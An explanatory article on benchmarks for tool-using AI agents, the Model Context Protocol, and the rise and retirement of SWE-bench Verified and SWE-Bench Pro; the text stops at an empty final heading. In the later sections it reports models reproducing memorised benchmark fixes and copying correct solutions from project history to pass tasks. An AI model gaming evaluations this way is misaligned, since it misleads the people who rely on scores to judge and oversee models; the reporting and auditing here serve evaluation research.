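# Benchmarks for tool-using AI agents, and whether Model Context Protocol servers need their own SWE-bench

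## How tool-using agents, MCP servers and benchmarks work

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it call tools, read the results and decide what to do next. The tools are ordinary software, such as search engines, databases, calendars and payment services. Since late 2024, agents have reached many of these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside programs. Researchers measure how well agents use tools with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark for agents that write software, tests them on real problem reports from public code projects. MCP has many benchmarks but none with the same standing, and whether it needs one is an open question.

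### One run of an agent

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take a coat to a meeting in New York. The model has no access to today's weather. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies prompts, tools, limits and retries. It gives the model a block of text containing standing instructions, the user's question and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a machine-readable definition of the arguments the tool accepts. *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol's specification, uses a tool named `get_weather` as its example. The tool is described as getting the current weather for a location, and its schema requires one argument, `location`, which holds a city name or zip code.

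The model now produces a tool call instead of an answer. The call is a structured request to run `get_weather` with `location` set to "New York". The harness extracts the request from the model's output, runs the weather program on the model's behalf, and adds the result (72°F, partly cloudy) to the text. Then it runs the model again on the longer text. The model may call another tool, such as the calendar to check whether the meeting continues into the evening, or write the final answer, which ends the loop. Most harnesses also stop a run that reaches its limit on steps, time or money.

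The model usually receives only a tool's name, description and schema. That hardly matters with three tools, but with two hundred, several of which look suitable, a vague description can lead a capable model to choose the wrong one. Error messages matter for a similar reason. Under the MCP specification, a call to a tool that does not exist produces a protocol error, which a model can rarely do much about. A call with a departure date in the past produces a tool execution error, and the specification advises applications to show that message to the model so that it can correct the date and try again. A run can therefore succeed despite a failed call, and how often it does depends partly on how well the tool's developer wrote the error message.

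### The Model Context Protocol

Without a common protocol, developers have to write a separate connector for each combination of AI application and tool. Three applications and three tools need 3 × 3 = 9 custom integrations, but only 3 + 3 = 6 connections if they all use the same protocol (Schlapbach, 2026, *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*).

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this protocol. One server might wrap a weather service, another a company's customer database. The application that the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor, contains a client that handles the connection to the server. In the weather example, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request and receives the names, descriptions and schemas of the server's tools, which the application passes to the model. When the model picks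 `get_weather`, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the argument "New York", and the server returns the text about the temperature. Any application with an MCP client can use the same server without new code.

David Soria Parra proposed the Model Context Protocol, an open protocol, to Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024, and they built it together. Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024, along with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub, Postgres and a few other systems. A year later, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), the company donated it to a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI had founded together. The protocol's existing maintainers continued to run it. Two of them, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), report in *Two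 Years of MCP Builders* that the official developer libraries were downloaded more than 90 million times in November 2025 and more than 700 million times in the thirty days to 23 November 2026. Automated builds inflate these counts, which makes them a poor estimate of the number of users, but are unlikely to explain growth this large on their own.

The number of MCP servers has grown too. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, found 124,267 distinct server projects across 17 marketplaces. The official MCP Registry, which opened in preview in September 2025, is a catalogue of servers and stores no server code. According to *The MCP Registry*, in the Model Context Protocol's documentation, each entry records a server's name, where to find it and how to start it, while ratings and curation are left to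 the marketplaces that draw on the registry. A listing does not guarantee that a server works. In a random draw from the registry by Afsar (2026), reported in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, fewer than half of the servers completed the opening exchange of messages.

The version of the specification dated 28 July 2026 removed the protocol's handshake and session, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Previously, a client opened a connection with a handshake, and the server could reply with a session number that the client had to repeat in every later request. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* shows that this caused problems when many copies of a server ran behind one address, because a request failed if it reached a copy that did not recognise the session. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any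 copy of the server can handle it.

Servers can still keep information between calls, but the model has to refer to it explicitly. In the specification's shopping cart example, a call to `create_basket` returns an identifier, `bsk_a1b2c3`, which the model must include each time it calls `add_item`. The model therefore has to keep track of the right basket, and a tester can see in the record of the run if it loses the identifier. The new version also forbids a server to vary its tool list between connections, although the list may still change over time or with the caller's permissions. This makes it easier to offer every system under test the same tools.

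Benchmark designers will have to deal with further changes to MCP. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced two releases a year, the next on 30 March 2027. Designers who build a benchmark on real servers can keep them at an old version, which will gradually become less like what people use, or update them with each release, after which they can no longer compare this year's scores with last year's.

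### The parts of a benchmark

Turning the weather question into a test takes five things.

- **Task.** The request to the agent, together with a statement of what counts as success.
- **Environment.** The world in which the agent acts: the servers, and the files, accounts or records behind them. Live weather would give each system a different question, so a tester might serve a recorded result to all of them, a technique known as replay.
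- **Harness.** The software that runs the loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this "agent harness" from the "evaluation harness", which launches the runs and collects the scores. On its own, the word usually means the agent harness.
- **Grader.** The procedure that decides whether an attempt succeeded.
- **Metric.** The rule that turns many verdicts into one number.

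Graders cause the most trouble. An agent may say that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation, and a grader that checks only the agent's final message will wrongly pass it. End-state grading avoids this by checking the files, records or databases that the agent leaves behind. A short program can do this, which makes the grading fast, cheap and repeatable, but such programs are brittle and tend to reject correct results in a form that their developers did not foresee. For open-ended work, such as a research summary, many benchmarks use a model judge, a second language model that scores the answer against a list of criteria. A model judge can handle varied wording, but its verdicts can change from one run to the next, and Anthropic advises checking them against those of human experts.

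Faults in the tasks also affect the scores. Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, which found that a task could ask for a script without naming a file path. The grader looked for the script at one specific path, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. If a leading model fails a task in all 100 attempts, Anthropic advises suspecting the task before the model.

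### pass@1 and pass^k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Careful testers therefore run each task several times. The main score reported is usually pass@1, the share of tasks a system solves in a single attempt. With repeated runs, pass@1 is the average success rate.

An average can hide a good deal. A shop that lets an agent handle refunds needs it to get the same kind of request right every time, and for this purpose Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"): the chance that all of k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If a system makes n runs at a task and succeeds in c of them, the estimate for that task is

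pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The formula counts every possible group of k runs and asks what fraction of the groups contains only successes.

If a task succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, the formula gives 6/8, or 75%, for k = 1, which is pass@1. For k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%.

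The ratio of combinations is an unbiased estimate as long as the runs are independent. Raising 75% to the fourth power, which gives 32%, is simpler, but with few runs this method gives results that are too high on average. A success rate measured from eight runs varies around the true rate, and the fourth power magnifies the overestimates more than it shrinks the underestimates.

The similar-looking pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. On the same eight runs, pass@4 is 100%, because any four of them include at least one success. That figure is useful to a programmer who can test four candidate solutions and keep the one that works, but it would badly mislead the shop.

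Pass^k can also distinguish between systems with the same pass@1 score. If one system always solves the same three quarters of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 75% chance of solving each task, both score 75% at pass@1. At pass^4, the first still scores 75%, but the second scores about 32%.

### Models, harnesses and servers

The result of a run depends on the model, the harness and the server together, and an "MCP benchmark" may compare any of the three. Most published tests compare models. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) ranks them by how well they complete 1,000 tasks on 36 real servers with a total of 220 tools. Tang and colleagues list similar tests, including MCP-Universe with 11 servers, MCP-Bench with 28 and LiveMCPBench with 70. The servers are a fixed part of these tests, so a high score shows that a model managed to use them, but not whether the servers were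 any good.

To compare harnesses, the software around a model, a tester changes the harness and keeps the model and tasks the same. *Harness-Bench* (2026) does this for ten models under seven harnesses on 274 tasks. For MCP, *Mingbird* (2026) mentions the CAIS Arena, a test that puts one model into six agent frameworks connected to a single MCP server.

Changing the harness can greatly affect an agent's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a coding benchmark under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own. Some gaps like this have causes other than better harness design. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. It also criticises earlier work for not checking whether changing the harness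 moves a score more than rerunning the same test does. Its own experiments found real effects only in particular pairings of model and harness, and a harness that helped one model could hurt another. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific work under both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and neither harness was consistently better.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) pooled scores from many benchmarks and found that the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness. The choice of model probably matters more in general, but the harness can still account for the whole difference between any two scores. The paper's statistical analysis gives each harness one average effect for all models, so a harness that raises one model's score by ten points and lowers another's by ten would show an effect of about zero.

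Comparing servers means keeping the model, harness and tasks the same and changing only the server. Such a test would help users choose between tools that do the same job. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools from different servers that all send an email through Gmail, and 98.5% of the tools in their collection had at least one functional alternative. Usage figures can't replace this kind of test. The software company PostHog publishes an "MCP leaderboard" that mainly counts which models and applications call the company's own server. It also lists error rates, which in one week of October 2026 were 4.8% for calls from Claude Code and 2.0% for calls from OpenAI Codex. The two groups of users do different work, so these rates can't be used to rank the harnesses or the server.

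*Evaluation Report on MCP Servers* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several widely used servers five months after MCP's release. It tested them on web search and database search with the same model and prompt, and measured accuracy, time and the amount of text the model had to process. The servers differed significantly in both accuracy and efficiency. Using MCP brought no noticeable gain over function calls, in which developers connect a tool directly to the application, as one would expect of a protocol meant to save integration work. The rankings have little use today because the experiment covered only two kinds of task and used models that are now well out of date. A more durable finding is that a server became more effective when its developers improved the arguments the model has to fill in.

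## SWE-bench and the growth of coding agents

Before SWE-bench, coding benchmarks such as HumanEval mostly consisted of self-contained puzzles with answers a few lines long. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) tested whether models could fix problems that users had reported in popular open-source projects. The best model at the time solved 1.96% of the tasks. By September 2026, the best model solved 97% of a screened subset. Over that period, companies came to use SWE-bench as their main measure of coding agents, which makes it the obvious precedent for a shared MCP benchmark.

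### How a SWE-bench task is made

SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and its history in repositories. A user who finds a bug writes a public report called an issue. A programmer with a fix submits a proposed code change called a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Careful programmers include tests, which are short programs that run the repaired code and check the result.

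Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 Python projects. They kept the 11,407 that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran each candidate's tests without and then with the fix, and kept it only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, 850 of them from the web framework Django.

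The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood just before the fix. It does not see the human fix or the tests that came with it. It submits a patch, which is a file listing the lines to add and remove. To grade the patch, a program applies it and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, so they check whether the problem is gone. The pass-to-pass tests pass both with and without the human fix, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent gets credit for the task only if every test in both groups passes.

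The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The human-written fix changes about 15 lines in a codebase of nearly 400,000, so finding the right lines is much of the difficulty.

### One task from issue to verdict

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy's function `kernS` turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` crashed because the variable `kern` was "referenced before assignment", meaning that the program tried to read the variable before it had a value.

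An agent might search the repository for `kernS`, open the file that defines it and run the user's example to reproduce the crash. The error message points to the line `hit = kern in s`. The agent can read the code above that line to work out why `kern` has no value there for this input. It changes the code, runs the example again and submits the patch.

The grader starts from a clean copy of the old repository, adds the hidden tests and applies the agent's patch. The fail-to-pass test, which crashes on the old code, requires `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` to equal `2*x/(x-1)`. The older tests in the same file must still pass. How the agent made the repair and what it wrote about it don't affect the result, so this is a form of end-state grading.

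The tests can also catch a wrong fix that looks right. Jimenez and colleagues describe a model's attempt to fix a bug in Sphinx, a documentation generator that formatted one kind of heading wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model edited the correct function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. A test that ran with the setting off exposed the mistake. The patch might have satisfied the user who reported the bug, but it would have changed the output for people who had the setting off.

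### Why the recipe was cheap

Writing a realistic task and a reliable grader usually takes an expert's time. SWE-bench avoided most of this work because users had already written the requests, and programmers had already written the fixes and tests. Maintainers had vetted every fix before merging it, as the research group Epoch AI points out. The archive of merged fixes therefore supplied both the tasks and the graders, and a script could check that each fix changed the test results. MCP has no comparable archive of finished requests with checks attached.

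Old versions of a program often need old versions of other software, so Jimenez and colleagues set up an environment by hand for each release of each project. They read the project's documentation to find out which Python version and other packages each release needed.

The tests made grading easy, but programmers had written each one to check a particular fix, so it could reject other correct fixes. People learned how often this happened only when they reviewed the tasks one by one.

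### SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified

Running all 2,294 tasks is slow and expensive, so Jimenez and colleagues also offer SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks that are more self-contained and mainly involve fixing bugs.

OpenAI had a different concern, that a benchmark would make models look less capable than they are if some of its tasks were impossible. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, covers how well models can do software work on their own. OpenAI found issues too vague to act on, tests that rejected correct fixes, and environments in which tests failed whatever the agent did. In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reported that a function ignored its `copy` argument. The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the programmers had settled on in a discussion the agent could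 not see.

To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. This strict rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some good ones. In August 2024, OpenAI and the original SWE-bench team released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

GPT-4o, running in a harness called Agentless, scored 16% on the full set and 33.2% on Verified. The scores differ partly because Verified is easier. Fewer than 10% of its tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with about 22% of the full set. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks. It did not remove them all, and OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 after finding contamination and more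 faulty tests.

### From 2% to 97%

In the first experiments, a search program picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model, which could not take any actions, had to write a patch from them in one go. Jimenez and colleagues encouraged others to try agents, and several of the same researchers soon did so. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and let it run code before it submitted a patch.

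Companies then took over the top of the leaderboard. In October 2024 Anthropic raised the record on Verified from 45% to 49% with a harness that had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Augment Code's *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* describes the startup's entry, which added a second model to combine results. The later scores in the table come from two news reports of model releases, TestingCatalog's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Opus 4.1 with 74.5% SWE-bench score* (2025) and Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5, claiming it's the world's best model*, and from an independent leaderboard, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

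| Date | Model | Harness | Task set | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | None (file search, one answer) | Full | 1.96% | Jimenez and colleagues |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-agent | Full | 12.47% | Yang and colleagues |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | Verified | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's two-tool harness | Verified | 49% | Anthropic |
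| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with o1 | Augment Code's own | Verified | 65.4% | Augment Code |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's own setup | Verified | 74.5% | TestingCatalog |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's own setup | Verified | 80.9% | Neowin |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 95.0% | Vals AI |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 97.0% | Vals AI |

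Vals AI has since retired the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best scores are too close to the maximum to tell systems apart.

The rows are only roughly comparable, even within Verified. Vals AI runs most models in mini-SWE-agent, a very small harness, and measured 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, below the record of 80.9%. Digital Applied (2026) lists 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, while Vals AI measured 82.0%. But for Claude Opus 5, Vals AI's result was one point higher than the 96.0% in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

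Small differences between models can depend on who ran the test. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* compiles Anthropic's own results, in which Claude Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by half a point. But the programmer Simon Willison saw Opus 4.5 ahead by about a point (five tasks on Verified) on the official leaderboard, which used the same harness for both models.

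### A common target that anyone could run

By 2026 Verified had become "a standard metric reported in frontier model releases", according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Anthropic still reported it for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, five months after OpenAI advised developers to stop. The test may have stayed in use partly because leaving out a figure that competitors publish invites questions.

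Outsiders could check these figures because OpenAI and the SWE-bench team had released Verified with a new evaluation harness based on Docker. Docker packages a program in a container with the other software it needs, so that it runs in much the same way on different machines. This largely solved the problem of old software needing old packages, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic had tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. The effect on scores is probably small, since leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and models had already solved 11 of the 16 in earlier runs.

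Epoch AI also cuts off internet access and deletes all repository history from after the issue, so that an agent cannot look up the human fix. In February 2026 it upgraded its harness, environments and token limits and retested its main models, and their scores rose significantly. Because it changed all three at once, the harness's contribution is unknown, but the increase shows that sharing tasks and containers is not enough to make two testers' scores comparable.

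### Comparing harnesses on one model

SWE-bench also gave researchers a fixed set of tasks for comparing harnesses. On SWE-bench Lite, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.67% of tasks when it had to answer in a single response. It solved 11.0% when Yang and colleagues let it use an ordinary Linux command line, and 18.0% when it used SWE-agent's commands, which were designed for language models. Being able to act and see the results added about eight percentage points, and SWE-agent's commands added another seven.

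SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. Its edit command rejects changes that introduce certain errors, such as invalid syntax, and prompts the model to try again. When a search finds more than 50 matches, the tool prompts the model to write a narrower query instead of listing them. Yang and colleagues tested these choices by changing them one at a time. The score fell from 18.0% to 10.3% without the edit command, and to 12.7% with a viewer that showed whole files.

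Yang and colleagues found that their agent scored 12.0% with a search tool that showed one match at a time, and 15.7% with no special search tool. Many code editors show matches this way for people, but the agent went through every match, which could use up its budget. An MCP server could cause the same problem if its developer copies an interface that works well for people.

Anthropic found similar problems when it built its two tools. Models lost track of which folder they were in, so Anthropic made the editing tool accept only full file paths. To change a file, the model had to quote the text it was replacing. If that text did not appear exactly once, the tool returned an error and the model could try again.

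Developers soon began to compete on harnesses. Ganhotra (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, noted that the same Claude model ranked third on the leaderboard with the open-source harness OpenHands and ninth with Anthropic's own. The top two entries, from Amazon and a company called devlo, came with almost no explanation of how they worked. When a leaderboard accepts such entries, other developers can see what is possible but learn little about how to achieve it.

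Better models later made much of this work unnecessary. The SWE-agent team built mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line. *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0* reports that the agent scores over 74% on Verified and that much of the special tooling of 2024 is "not needed at all to build a useful agent". The official SWE-bench site now runs every model in this harness so that people can compare the models themselves. The site warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of the harness may still not be comparable, because version 2 uses structured tool calls and version 1 extracts commands from plain text.

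Vals AI's results include a few models in more than one harness:

| Model | Harness | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

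The commercial harnesses solved fewer tasks than the minimal one, but Claude Code and Codex cost at most half as much and finished about four times as fast. Many users would accept that tradeoff, but a ranking by score alone doesn't show it.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) argues that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete. Vals AI's results do not rule this out, because Verified contains few long tasks. The developers who screened it estimated that 455 of its 500 tasks would take under an hour.

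### Reusing the recipe for training

Jimenez and colleagues also used their method for building the test to collect training data, gathering 19,000 issues and their fixes from 37 other Python projects. They trained two versions of CodeLlama on this data, because the original open model had been unable to follow the task's instructions. The larger version, SWE-Llama 13B, solved 3.97% of SWE-bench when given exactly the files that needed editing, close to Claude 2's 4.80%. When a search program chose the files, it solved only 0.70%, against 1.96% for Claude 2. SWE-Llama had learned to edit every file it received, which was a drawback when most of the files were irrelevant.

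These training examples did not have to include tests, so a model could copy human fixes but could not check whether its own fixes worked. Later projects, including SWE-Gym, SWE-smith, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench, added tests that a model can run during training. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much training on such tasks has improved the leading models. Anthropic, for example, describes the training data of Claude Opus 5 only as a mix of public, private and synthetic data.

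Other benchmarks have used the same method. The SWE-bench team has added a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages and another of 480 tasks whose issues include images. The company Cognition built FrontierCode from 150 real pull requests and added criteria for code quality alongside the usual hidden tests.

### Did SWE-bench cause the progress?

Most of the rise in SWE-bench scores probably came from better models, which the benchmark measured but did not create. Models were improving at almost everything during these years, and no one can test how those years would have gone without a shared coding benchmark. The best available evidence comes from comparisons that keep either the harness or the model the same.

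Newer models score far higher even when the harness stays the same. In Anthropic's two-tool harness, Claude 3 Opus scored 22% and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49%. In mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 scored 69.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%.

In the first year, though, harnesses mattered a great deal. OpenAI noted in August 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early file-search setup to 28.3% with a harness called CodeR. SWE-bench probably sped up work on harnesses. Yang and colleagues used its development tasks to design SWE-agent's commands and its test tasks to measure their effect, and startups could compete on its public ranking. The gains also carried over to at least one other test. SWE-agent scored 87.7% on the Python part of HumanEvalFix, a set of short debugging problems, where GPT-4 without an agent had scored 47.0%.

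But harness work also depended on having capable enough models. Yang and colleagues tried Llama 3 and found its context window too short for an agent to work through a repository. A minimal harness now matches or beats elaborate ones on Verified, so some of what SWE-bench encouraged people to build was useful for only a year or two.

SWE-bench may also have improved the models themselves by giving AI companies a target to train for. Models have made substantial progress on other coding tests too, which would be unlikely if companies had trained too narrowly for SWE-bench. On FrontierBench, a set of difficult command-line tasks in science and engineering, Anthropic measured 18.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.4% for Claude Opus 5. On FrontierCode, the same two models scored 46.5% and 53.4%. These gains show that the newer model was better at programming in general, but not that SWE-bench was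 the reason.

Scores on Verified are still a poor guide to how models rank on harder work. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports results on a tougher test that also judges whether the code is well designed. Claude Fable 5, which scored 95.0% on Verified, solved 46.5% of the tasks, or 29.1% once design counted. GPT-5.5 was 12 points behind it on Verified but solved 56.8% of the tasks, or 15.9% once design counted. Because GPT-5.5 ranked higher when design was not counted, a team choosing a model by its Verified score could pick the wrong one for its work.

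## How SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro lost their value as measures

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It found so many faulty tasks that it stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Five months later, it audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation.

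### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI ran its model o3 on Verified 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had a flaw in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable person or model.

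The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was an overly narrow test that accepted only one way of writing a correct fix. One example comes from pylint, a Python code checker that can also draw diagrams of a program. A user reported that the diagrams ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name even though the issue never mentions it. An agent that fixes the diagrams with a function of any other name gets an import error before any check runs.

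Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking for behaviour the description left out. SymPy, the algebra library, has a function called `nthroot_mod` that solves xⁿ = a mod p. A user reported that it missed the root x = 0 when a is divisible by p. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues with the same function, and its tests cover all three. The agent receives only the report about the missing root. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

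The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because o3 kept failing them, which made the group more likely to include tasks that reject correct work. The faulty tasks number 82, or 16.4% of Verified. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Few of those are likely to reject correct work, since o3 solved them consistently, but some may accept incorrect work, which an audit of failures would miss. Epoch AI considered the error rate of Verified relatively low, and one faulty task in six did matter less when the best models were solving only half of the tasks.

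### Evidence that models had memorised fixes

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, then included it in its solution. The model could have learned this from Django's release notes without seeing the benchmark, but it still had information that the task was supposed to withhold.

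To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified. It gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, human fix and tests, and 15 turns to try different prompts. GPT-5 could also write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task the replies contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer, and OpenAI's staff then reviewed those cases by hand.

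All three models reproduced details of fixes for at least some tasks. Given part of a sentence from a Django issue, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition the fix added, in the right file and method. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted word for word a comment the fix deleted. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier and returned details of the issue and the new code from the fix.

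This is strong evidence that all three models had trained on some of the fixes. It does not show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI did not report how many tasks it could extract in this way. A model that can recall a fix when questioned also may not use it when working on the task. OpenAI did find evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen in training, because they knew details that the task descriptions left out.

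### The ceiling on a faulty benchmark

Simple arithmetic shows what faulty tasks do to the highest scores. Let f be the share of tasks that reject correct work, p a model's success rate on the sound tasks and g its success rate on the faulty ones. Then

score = (1 − f) × p + f × g

With f at 16.4%, a model that solves every sound task and no faulty one scores 83.6%. Any points above that come from faulty tasks, where the model must guess or remember something the description leaves out, such as the name `get_annotation`.

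Suppose two models both solve every sound task, but one passes 30% of the faulty tasks and the other 80%. They would score 88.5% and 96.7%, and a buyer would see a gap of about eight points that comes entirely from the faulty tasks.

Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on Verified, which means it passed 485 of the 500 tasks. If 418 tasks are sound, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of those passes could be due to skill, since a model that knows how open-source programmers usually name things will guess better, and OpenAI did not say that every faulty task was impossible. But it is impossible to tell from the score how many were due to skill rather than luck or a memorised fix.

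Scores well below the ceiling are less affected. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) ran 18 models on Verified in a single harness and recorded scores from 64.0% to 89.4%. Verified can probably still distinguish a model that scores 64% from one that scores 80%.

### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor to Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro* lists 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public, 858 are held out and 276 come from startups' private code. Each public task has a written list of requirements and interfaces, which should tell the agent any names the tests rely on.

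*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared within a day of OpenAI's recommendation and reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient. In one task, the agent must let people register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address. Another task, from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has tests that fail a correct solution. Flipt's programmers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of" and had written tests to match. They later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark kept the old tests.

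In mid-June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm replaced it with DeepSWE. The change raised the score of GPT-5.5 in Codex from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73.

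OpenAI published its own audit in July. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains, an automated filter first went through the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed:

- **Agents supervised by a researcher.** Agents based on Codex ran the tests, searched the repository and studied why models had failed. After several such passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
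- **Human engineers.** Five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinion before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, which is between the two results. This is a share of the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for Verified. It may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers judged the main fault to be tests that let incomplete work pass, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

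Other tests were too strict. The Decoder describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. Some of SWE-Bench Pro's faults raise scores and others lower them, so its highest achievable score is not simply 100% minus 30%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and nobody could say how much of that rise was real. OpenAI retracted its recommendation without naming a replacement, but called for new benchmarks written by experienced software developers.

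### Scale AI's repairs

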